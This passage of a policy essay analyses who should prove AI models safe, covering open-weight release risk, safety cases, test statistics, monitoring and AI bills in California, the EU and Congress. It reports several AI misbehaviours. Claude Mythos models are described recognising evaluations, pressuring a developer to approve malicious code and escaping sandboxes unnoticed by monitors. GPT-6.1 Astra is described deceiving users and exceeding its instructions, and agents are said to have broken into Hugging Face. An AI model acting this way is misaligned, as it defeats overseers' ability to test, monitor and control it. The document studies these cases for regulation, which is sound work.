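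The researchers did not retrain the rival models and so probably underestimated them, which made the comparison more cautious. But it may have been too favorable in other respects, because the training sets were small, most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and a better-equipped attacker might have gotten more out of the model. OpenAI also chose the threshold and judged the result. Still, the company produced far more evidence than a critic without its training tools and budget could have, which is a reason to put at least the burden of production on developers.

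### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot took a different precaution with K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released as a service in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarizes the company's account, in which the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws kept rising as training continued. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the training exercises. It removed both, kept the ordinary programming tasks, and compared the resulting model with a version trained without the cuts.

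The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the program and a short hint, and had up to three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives Moonshot's scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
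| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But further training had raised the score by 57.2 points, and the cuts lowered it by only 9.5, about a sixth of that gain. OpenAI got a similar result with gpt-oss. It roughly halved some of the biology material in the training data, yet the model did about as well on biology as a comparable model trained without that reduction. A model that is good at programming in general has much of what it needs for hacking, so removing the obvious material has a limited effect.

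The 81% figure is also for the model as Moonshot released it. Someone who retrained it on security material, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, might recover some of the difference. Anyone has been able to try this since November 4, when the weights appeared on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

Whether K3.1 Pro added any risk depends on the baseline. It solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, which Moonshot had published three months before, but fewer than DeepSeek's model. Moonshot did not want open weights to extend the limit of what AI can do in hacking, and it used a third baseline, saying that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This is a weak measure of marginal risk, because the company behind a closed model can watch for attacks, block the attackers' accounts and withdraw the model.

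### Proof that arrives after publication

UK AISI describes open release of a dangerous model as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". If the developer finds a problem later, it can publish a better version, but nobody has to switch. Limiting who may download the weights also offers little protection. Meta tried this with its first LLaMA model in 2023, and the weights soon spread beyond the people it had approved.

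In the earlier example with losses of 9 and 1, the threshold for blocking was a 10% chance of harm, or about 53% if someone could stop the harm after a tenth of the damage. By that reckoning, a model with a 30% chance of harm should be offered as a service while its weights stay private.

A rule that waits for "demonstrated" harm therefore works much better for hosted models than for published weights. Fake sexual images illustrate the problem with published weights. By early 2024 there was very clear evidence of harm, with identifiable victims in several countries. But the image models were already on a great many computers, and Kapoor and colleagues thought it generally infeasible to stop their spread. They recommended acting against versions tuned to make such images and against distribution of the images. Late proof can still justify measures like these, but it cannot reverse the models'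 publication.

A waiting period would avoid part of the problem. Moonshot offered both K3 and K3.1 Pro as services for about a week and a half before publishing the weights. A longer interval would give outsiders time to test a model while its developer could still change or cancel the release. Most customers could use the service in the meantime. Researchers who need the weights, and hospitals and others who cannot send their data to an outside service, would still get the model, but months later.

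### Small steps on a rising baseline

Each published model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. Suppose a rule allows any release that raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by no more than 2 percentage points above its level with existing open models. If the chance starts at 5%, ten releases can raise it to 25% without breaking the rule, even though a regulator would have refused a single model that added 20 points.

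Blocking the tenth release would only keep the chance at 23%, and its developer could fairly complain of losing the whole benefit of its model to avoid a rise of 2 percentage points. Every release may be reasonable when judged on its own, so only a limit on the total risk, set before the early releases, would prevent this buildup. Wallace and colleagues saw the danger and urged developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, in case a series of releases reached dangerous levels "even without any clear step change".

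The steps can also be large. On Moonshot's test, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 52 points above K3. Once one developer has published a model like that, others can match it and truthfully say that they add no harm, so the least cautious developer in the world sets the baseline for all the rest.

### Defenders, and publishers in other countries

Those who favor publication answer that open models help defenders too. Security teams can use them to find flaws before attackers do, and Moonshot mentions old software that rarely gets a security review. Defenders can also see their own source code and logs, which attackers often cannot. But an attacker needs only one flaw, and finding a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix.

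UK AISI sees the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. This supports giving defenders early access to a powerful model and delaying the release of its weights at least until they have used it. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder, took the institute's tests to mean that the gap is shrinking.

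Amodei doubts that the argument carries over to biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while vaccines and other defenses would take years to make and distribute even in the best case. If he is right, a presumption in favor of publishing that suits hacking could be far too lax for biology.

The other common reply is that restrictions at home achieve little if developers abroad publish anyway. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argues that American limits would guarantee that the world builds its software on foreign models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes Chinese labs as already the global default for open weights and proposes a legal safe harbor for American ones.

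This reply is only partly right, because it depends on benefits that a foreign model cannot supply, such as sales for American companies or freedom from Chinese suppliers. Those benefits are real but much narrower than the benefits to research and competition in general. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a foreign developer will soon publish an equally capable model. Blocking the American one then prevents an expected loss of only 1.8 instead of 9, which alone would raise the threshold for blocking it from 10% to about 36%. But if the foreign model were equally useful for good purposes, the expected loss from blocking the American model would also shrink by four-fifths, from 1 to 0.2, and the threshold would return to 10%.

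Foreign developers also respond to what others do. Moonshot justified K3.1 Pro by pointing to closed models that were already public, so its self-imposed limit will rise as those models improve. If American companies then cite Moonshot as the reason to publish their own weights, each side will be using the other's releases as an excuse for its own.

In December 2026 the debate turned to whether the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would end open publication in the United States. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A company that hosts a model can watch for such actions and correct them, but a company that has published the weights cannot. If developers were liable for versions that strangers had altered, few could afford to publish a powerful model, even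 if the law never mentioned open weights. Liability only for the model as released would leave them more room to publish, because they could test that version thoroughly first.

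## The proposal that developers must show safety first

Some AI policy researchers propose reversing the default, so that a developer may not release its most powerful models, or in some versions even train them, until it has convinced a regulator that the risk is below a set limit. If the evidence is missing or unconvincing, the project stops. Driftnet fleets faced much the same rule after 1989.

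In 2023 the policy researcher Akash Wasil argued in an online post that companies should have to show beyond a reasonable doubt that their models were safe. Outside auditors were starting to test new models for dangerous abilities, and Wasil did not think the auditors should have to prove a model dangerous. The 1952 protocol set the same standard of proof for moving the salmon line.

Wasil and Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI developed the idea later that year in a paper for Britain's AI Safety Summit. *Taking control* (Miotti 2025), a later version of that paper, proposes two limits on the computing used to train a model. Below the lower limit, developers would carry on as before. Between the limits, they would have to give a regulator "affirmative evidence" that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. Above the upper limit, only a new international institution could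 train models. Miotti would start the upper limit at 10²⁴ calculations, which he says is around the size of ChatGPT. Every frontier model of 2026 is far above that limit, so a company could not build one whatever evidence it gave.

In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) left out the cap and described how a regulator might run the rest. Affirmative safety means a developer has to show that risk is below a set limit before going ahead. The regulator would list the kinds of catastrophe it cared about and set a limit for each. As illustrations, they suggested 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, the same for AI systems escaping human control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The rule would cover only highly capable systems that could harm society as a whole.

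By the earlier formula, a limit of 1 in 100,000 is right when the loss from a catastrophe is about 100,000 times the benefit of going ahead. A regulator could defend that ratio for an engineered pandemic, but less easily for hacking, for which Wasil and colleagues set the same limit.

The proposed limits also have no stated unit, such as a single model or everything a developer does in a year. If five developers each release ten models a year, the total risk could reach 1 in 2,000 a year with a limit for each model, but no more than 1 in 20,000 with a yearly limit for each developer. A regulator would have to choose the unit before anyone could comply.

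Both papers borrow from nuclear safety, where a reactor's designer must show that serious core damage should be expected less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate that frequency from the failure rates of pumps and valves, which operators have recorded for decades. Nobody has comparable records for frontier models, which developers replace every few months.

### The parts of a safety case

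The developer would normally submit its evidence as a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Marie Buhl and colleagues, divides a safety case into objectives that define "safe enough", arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope that limits the case to a particular system and use.

Suppose a company wants to offer a hosted model that knows enough biology to help a novice make a known pathogen. Its safety case might look like this:

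| Part | What the company would write |
|---|---|
| Objective | The chance that any novice gets meaningful help with a biological weapon is below 1 in 100 a year |
| Argument | A filter blocks almost every dangerous request, staff ban users who keep trying, and thieves cannot take the weights |
| Evidence | Tests of the filter, records of how soon staff ban such users, and an outside security audit |
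| Scope | This version of the model, as a hosted service, for one year |

The company is arguing that its controls would prevent harm. In another 2024 paper, Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe three other arguments a developer can make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that it could but would not, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. The first is the simplest to make, but it stops being true as models improve.

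A safety case can fail even when every test result in it is accurate. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, these filters did not run on conversations with the company's contractors. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself. A safety case stating that every conversation went through the filters would have been wrong for those eleven months, however well the filters did in tests.

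Wasil and colleagues ask for evidence about the company as well as the model, including its security, safety culture and emergency plans. Their technical evidence covers how the model behaves, what happens inside it and how the developer trained it. They also propose a test for tools that examine models' internal workings. Researchers would prepare a set of models that give identical answers to certain questions, but some would have learned to disobey when they seemed to be unmonitored. The developer would have to identify those models by examining only their internal workings. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no findings from such tools that would meaningfully strengthen a safety case.

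### How much a clean test proves

Most of the evidence therefore comes from testing behavior, and a simple formula gives the most that a clean set of tests can show. Suppose the filter in the example misses a fraction *f* of dangerous requests, and the company tries *n* of them, each independent of the others. The chance that the filter blocks them all is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *f* at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time:

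(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so

***f* ≈ 3/*n***

After 3,000 trials without a miss, the company can conclude only that the filter misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests. To show that it misses fewer than 1 in 100,000, the company would need 300,000 trials without a miss. A single miss in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 1 in 630. The same arithmetic applied to the fishery observers, who saw no drowned whales but could not rule out 28 deaths.

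If users send 5,000 dangerous requests a year, a filter with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 will let about five through. To meet the objective of 1 in 100 a year with the filter alone, the company would need a miss rate of no more than 1 in 500,000, which would take 1.5 million clean trials to show. If it banned people quickly enough to cut dangerous requests to 100 a year, 30,000 clean trials would be enough. A second safeguard can therefore save a lot of testing, provided that the company also has good evidence that it works.

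The formula also assumes that each trial adds new information. If the 3,000 requests are rewordings of 30 ideas, and the filter treats every version of an idea alike, the company has in effect run only 30 trials, and the bound is about 1 in 10.

Real attackers look for a weakness and use it repeatedly, rather than choosing requests at random. In December 2025 the UK government reported that its testers now needed several hours, instead of minutes, to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. This was roughly a 40-fold improvement between generations of models, but the testers could still get past the protections of every system they tried. Miotti suggests, as one illustrative standard, that a jailbreak should cost more than $100,000. Several hours of an expert's time would cost far less, even at $1,000 an hour.

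The tests are even weaker evidence if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. When UK AISI examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). If a model like this behaved perfectly in 3,000 tests, there would be only 120 in which it didn't raise that possibility, and 120 clean trials support a bound of 1 in 40 on the failure rate. That bound may still be too generous, because a model can suspect a test without writing the suspicion down, or too harsh, because a model that suspects a test might have behaved just as well without the suspicion.

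XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an AISI test in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, pressured a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether this was because of better training or greater awareness of being tested. Good test scores alone can't settle the disagreement, because either could produce them.

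### Anthropic's case and METR's verdict

Anthropic already publishes something close to a safety case. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, might contribute to a catastrophe. They judged it "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

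Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this judgment on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities and that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Four arguments support the claim about misalignment, drawing on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the actual training, and alignment tests. The company rates such misalignment as "unlikely" based on two of these arguments and only "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two.

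Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose that each of two checks would miss a badly misaligned model 30% of the time. If they miss for unrelated reasons, both will miss it 9% of the time. If they miss because the model recognizes tests, both will miss it 30% of the time. One limitation Anthropic lists for its case is that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

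Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this part of the report for METR in October 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

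So the outcome depends on the standard of proof. The review suggests that Anthropic would succeed if it had to show that low risk was more likely than not, but it would fail if it had to show that the risk was below 1 in 100,000. The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited also has to be made again for each new model, and at some point it will no longer hold.

METR (2026) was stricter about an earlier report, in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR did not think the company had adequately supported that conclusion. Under affirmative safety the developer has to supply the evidence, so a regulator could agree with a developer's conclusion and still refuse permission because the support for it was inadequate.

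### Weaker monitoring and a canceled release

Anthropic's case also relies on monitoring, as most companies' cases probably will. A monitor is often another AI model that reads an agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, and raises an alarm or blocks an action. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the limits of many such techniques are poorly understood.

Several of the properties that make monitoring work are getting weaker, some of them "faster than we anticipated", according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the full AISI report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only do this with problems that would take the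 student up to about 6 minutes. A monitor learns less from reading a model's reasoning when the model can work out more without writing it down.

AISI also told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off the monitor in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. Counting those, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards, and the monitor had access only to the model's actions. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex steps.

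These results show that evidence about monitoring goes out of date quickly, though they do not show how often a model would escape in real use. A safety case that cited the earlier figure of under 15% would have been badly wrong about Mythos 5.2, so a regulator would have reason to limit each approval to a named model and a fixed period.

OpenAI applied a safety-first rule to itself in September 2026, when it canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated,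 and accessed apps*).

So a company can treat an unsatisfactory test as a reason to stop, even with a valuable product nearly ready. But OpenAI again judged its own model. It had also released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it still had a leading model to sell, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A developer with nothing else to sell would find the same decision much harder.

### Can anyone meet the standard?

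Critics of Wasil's post objected that nobody can prove an AI model safe, so the rule would amount to a ban. Its supporters answer that they use "proof" as other industries do. An aircraft maker has to show that crashes will be rare enough, not that its planes will never crash.

This answers the literal objection, but a practical one remains. Miotti concedes that AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety", and METR's reviews suggest that this was still true in 2026. A limit of 1 in 100,000 on the risk of loss of control would therefore stop every new frontier model until research caught up. The European Community's test for long driftnets had the same effect, because no fishery could pass it. Stopping new models may be the right policy for anyone who thinks the danger is great enough, but it is a pause, and its supporters should defend it as one.

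A regulator could instead begin with a looser limit and tighten it as methods improve. It would then have to avoid accepting safety claims just because developers can easily prove them. For example, a company might show rigorously that its model never produces a racial slur, but that has little bearing on whether the model could help someone make biological weapons.

The choice of evidence matters for the same reason. To find deception in a finished model, testers may have to outwit a system that is trying to mislead them. It may be easier to show that the training never encouraged deception. If a regulator settled on one set of behavioral tests, companies would work on passing those and have little reason to develop anything better.

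### Who can afford the proof

Large companies can pay for a safety case more easily than small ones. A $5 million case would add 1% to the cost of a $500 million model but 50% to the cost of a $10 million model. FAO similarly warned that small fisheries may struggle to pay for complex analyses.

Wasil and colleagues reply that their rule would apply only to high-risk systems, and Miotti's lower limit would exempt most AI development. That protects a startup building a tool to read X-rays, but it is less help to a small company that adapts a powerful open model, since the result might be as dangerous as the original. The original developer's safety case would cover the new version only if its scope included such changes.

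Established developers also have experience with earlier models, which a newcomer lacks and can't quickly buy. Anthropic bases one of its arguments on such experience. A public institute that tested models for free would reduce the difference in cost but could not supply that experience. A regulator could accept more outside testing instead, or let a newcomer start with a small group of customers and expand as evidence accumulates, much as the Fish Stocks Agreement lets a new fishery grow.

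### The cost of waiting

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle contradicts itself. Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against taking risks forbids every option. People who use the principle avoid the contradiction only by overlooking some risks.

Drug approval is the kind of case he describes, because patients can die while regulators review a good drug. Britain authorized the Pfizer covid vaccine on December 2, 2020, nine days before the United States did, when covid was killing more than 2,000 Americans a day. Delaying an AI model might similarly keep someone from finding a treatment, or from fixing a software flaw before criminals exploit it.

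Supporters of affirmative safety can accept much of this. Sunstein himself allows for special caution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, and the proposal mainly targets these. A short delay also does much less harm than a ban. Because OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1, its customers waited longer for a successor to GPT-6 Astra, but only by weeks.

A regulator may not keep approval delays short, because the public blames it for accidents it allowed and seldom notices the benefits it held up. Like a coastal state that ignores foreign crews' losses, it will tend to block too much. If approval takes a year, the model may be obsolete before it can be released, in which case the delay has the same effect as a ban.

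A deadline for the decision would help, but someone would have to decide what happens if the regulator misses it. Letting the developer go ahead would in effect return the burden of proof to an overworked regulator, while making the developer keep waiting would leave the deadline with no force. Partial release is a better compromise where the main danger is misuse. A company could offer the model to vetted customers, such as hospitals or security teams, while the regulator studied the case, so the people with the most to gain would not have to wait. Vetting customers helps much less if the danger is that the model itself will act against instructions.

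### Rivals who will not wait

A country that makes its developers wait may lose the lead to less careful ones abroad. Miotti proposes a treaty to address this risk. One major country would first limit the computing power its own developers could use and then invite others to join. Members would share technical expertise and restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that stayed out. He wanted most of the major AI powers to sign within a year of the British summit of November 2023, but no such treaty existed in December 2026.

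He also points out that companies had built the same objection into their voluntary safety policies. The 2023 policies let a company set aside its commitments if the company itself judged that a competitor was about to create an unacceptable risk. Many exceptions of this kind would make a duty to show safety first ineffective.

Even without a treaty, a government could apply its rule to every company that sells in its market, foreign or domestic. A Chinese developer that wanted American or European customers for a hosted model would have to make the same safety case as a local one. But the rule could not stop people from downloading weights published abroad, as the releases of Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro showed.

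The value of a lead over rivals depends on the danger. A lead gives a country's defenders time to prepare for hacking. But if a model might escape its developer's control, building it first means only that the accident happens in that country. The argument about rivals is therefore much stronger against a rule on hacking than against one on loss of control.

### Models that never leave the company

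A check before release does not cover what a company does with a model before then. Anthropic's August report covered a system called Model 2 that the company had no plans to release to the public, so a rule about release would not have applied to it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, where a misaligned model could do harm without reaching a customer.

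Small-scale incidents have already occurred during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. Claude Mythos 5 contacted a software developer during a safety test. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. The institute wants to help companies agree on good practice and is not asking for mandatory requirements.

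One remedy is to assess whole companies periodically, which METR (2026) considered more promising in its June progress report than a check each time a model is released publicly. An assessor could then look at internal systems and at safeguards that several models share. But if assessments come every six months, a company could build and use a new model between assessments, so it would also have to report any large jump in its models' abilities.

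Miotti would put the check earlier, before the company trains the model. This would cover internal use, but the developer would have to make a case for a model that does not yet exist. It could describe its security and training plans, but it would have to predict the model's abilities from those of earlier models. A prediction of GPT-6 Astra's unwritten reasoning based on the 6-minute limit of earlier models would have been wrong by a factor of more than six.

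## Laws and bills in California, the European Union and Congress

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that, like Miotti's plan, required developers to assess a model's safety before training it. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and others about as capable. A developer could make a "positive safety determination" if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability. The developer had to leave a safety margin and allow for changes that others might later make to the model.

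The bill's list of hazardous capabilities included helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon and helping someone do at least $500 million of damage by hacking critical infrastructure. Either counted only if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without the model, so the bill's test was a form of marginal risk.

### From excluding danger to taking care

A developer that made the determination certified it to a new state office under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the bill's other duties. A developer that could not make it could still train the model, but had to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and test the trained model. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained that somebody would use it to cause one of the listed harms. No official had to approve anything in advance. The developer had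 the burden of proof but also decided first whether it had met that burden, and the state could challenge the decision only afterwards.

Startups and developers of open models objected that nobody can rule out what strangers might do with a model. Legislators renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and later deleted it. They also limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train. In August 2024, after Anthropic and others asked for changes, they removed the threat of perjury and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". They also largely limited the penalties the attorney general could seek to violations that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

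"Reasonable care" is the ordinary test for negligence, and the side alleging negligence normally has to prove it. So by August, the burden of persuasion had mostly passed to the state. Developers kept the burden of production, because they still had to publish a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and file statements of compliance. The bill still barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm.

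The legislature passed this version, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model would be used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, but he agreed with Wiener that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe" before acting.

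Newsom's point about size is sound, but it is hard to reconcile with the other main complaint about the bill, that it would burden startups. Covering small, specialized models would have burdened many more startups.

### Disclosure without approval

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025) quotes Newsom as saying that the law balances protecting communities with letting the industry thrive. It has been in force since January 2026 and, like Wiener's earlier bill, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

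These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a report when it releases a new one. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or notify the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

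A developer that publishes nothing can still release its model. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. The law therefore relies mostly on companies' concern for their reputations and on how other people use the information developers publish.

A large developer also breaks the law if it fails to follow the framework it has published. But the developer chooses what to promise in that framework, and strict commitments carry more legal risk than vague ones, so some companies may promise less.

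*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement California's SB 53, presents the law as a way out of the evidence dilemma. Because companies hold most of the technical knowledge, the law lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the evidence, which officials can then check and use to write better rules. The report concedes that more should follow SB 53, and that California has to become better able to evaluate models and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws built on the same elements, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

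The approach works best if the early incidents are small. If a model breaks into a database, the Office of Emergency Services can learn from the report, and legislators can act on what the office learns. If the first incident is on the scale of a pandemic, a report within 24 hours might help the emergency response, but it would come too late to inform the decision to release the model.

### Europe's presumption of risk

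The European Union's AI Act places a burden of persuasion on developers, but only over which duties apply to them. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is "presumed to have high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. The law classes such a model as having systemic risk, meaning that it could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The provider, the company that puts the model on the market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or the company learns that it will.

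Article 52 lets the provider rebut the presumption by submitting, with its notification, "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, "exceptionally" and "due to its specific characteristics", poses no systemic risk. If the Commission is not convinced, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

The Commission bears the burden of proof for models below 10²⁵ operations. It may classify such a model as having systemic risk if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientists. The provider can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but it must give new reasons.

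A provider that fails to rebut the presumption may still sell its model, but it must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A mistaken classification therefore leads to some unnecessary testing and paperwork, whereas a dangerous model that escapes classification may go unexamined. Because the second error is so much worse, the Commission can reasonably rely on a rough indicator. The number of operations is a poor guide to what a particular model can do, but a company can estimate it before training begins, and it is much harder to dispute than a forecast of harm.

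### What the Commission must find

The providers' duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model if the documents it has obtained are "insufficient" to judge whether the provider is complying, or if it wants "to investigate systemic risks". It can require access to the model, including the source code, and appoint independent experts. A provider that refuses access risks a fine. The model can stay on sale during the evaluation.

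Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk if the Commission's evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". It can also require the provider to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Oddly, this stronger power is not conditional on serious concern, and the article requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong findings before upholding a withdrawal, because EU law generally requires measures to be proportionate. In either case the Commission has to justify its action, and a provider that has cooperated need not prove its model safe to keep it on the market.

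The AI Office may talk with the provider before the Commission orders anything. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

The first big test of the EU's rules may begin soon. On December 4, 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

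Some lawyers think the law does not cover these incidents, because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market. But Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of their models as well as from their sale and use. The Commission can argue that this duty would mean little if it excluded testing. It may also be able to show that some of the agents ran on models already on sale. Either way, the Commission would have to establish that the law applies before anyone considered the evidence of danger.

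### Three bills in Congress

Congress has passed no comparable law, but by early December 2026 it had three proposals that go further than the laws in California or the EU. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

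| | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| What the developer must show | Enough to win approval | No binding federal safety standard to meet | That the model meets government standards |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the company |
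| If the government does nothing | The model stays unreleased | The developer can release it | The developer can release it once it has passed the tests |
| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced December 3 | Revised bill proposed; original version in committee since July | Discussion draft released December 2 |

MONITOR comes closest to affirmative safety. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, promised oversight of the "most advanced--and most dangerous" AI development.

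FRONTIER grew out of a draft called the Great American AI Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published in June. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the draft would require developers to publish safety reports before releasing frontier models and to undergo audits by licensed private organizations. The penalty was $1 million for each violation.

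In July the two turned it into the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as introduced on July 23 and referred to two House committees. The new version cut the time developers had to report an incident from 15 days to 72 hours. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident required no actual harm, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's later revision.

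Without a binding standard, the government may struggle to use its power to block a release. Suppose tests suggest a 30% chance that a model would substantially help criminals with hacking. Under MONITOR, the regulator can withhold approval until the developer has an answer to this concern. Under FRONTIER, the government has to decide for itself that 30% is too high and then defend that decision. Under SAFE, the decision would depend on a standard that both sides could read in advance.

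SAFE would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which a check at release would miss. The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow, restrict the inputs to developing new models, and require human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that it could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. A limit on capability growth would not require anyone to prove that a particular model was dangerous, but someone would have to measure the growth reliably.

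Maloy, the only Republican sponsor of the three bills, says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. That is closer to a duty to produce evidence than to a duty to prove safety. The draft is stricter, because the Commerce Secretary could stop a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous even if its developer had met every requirement.

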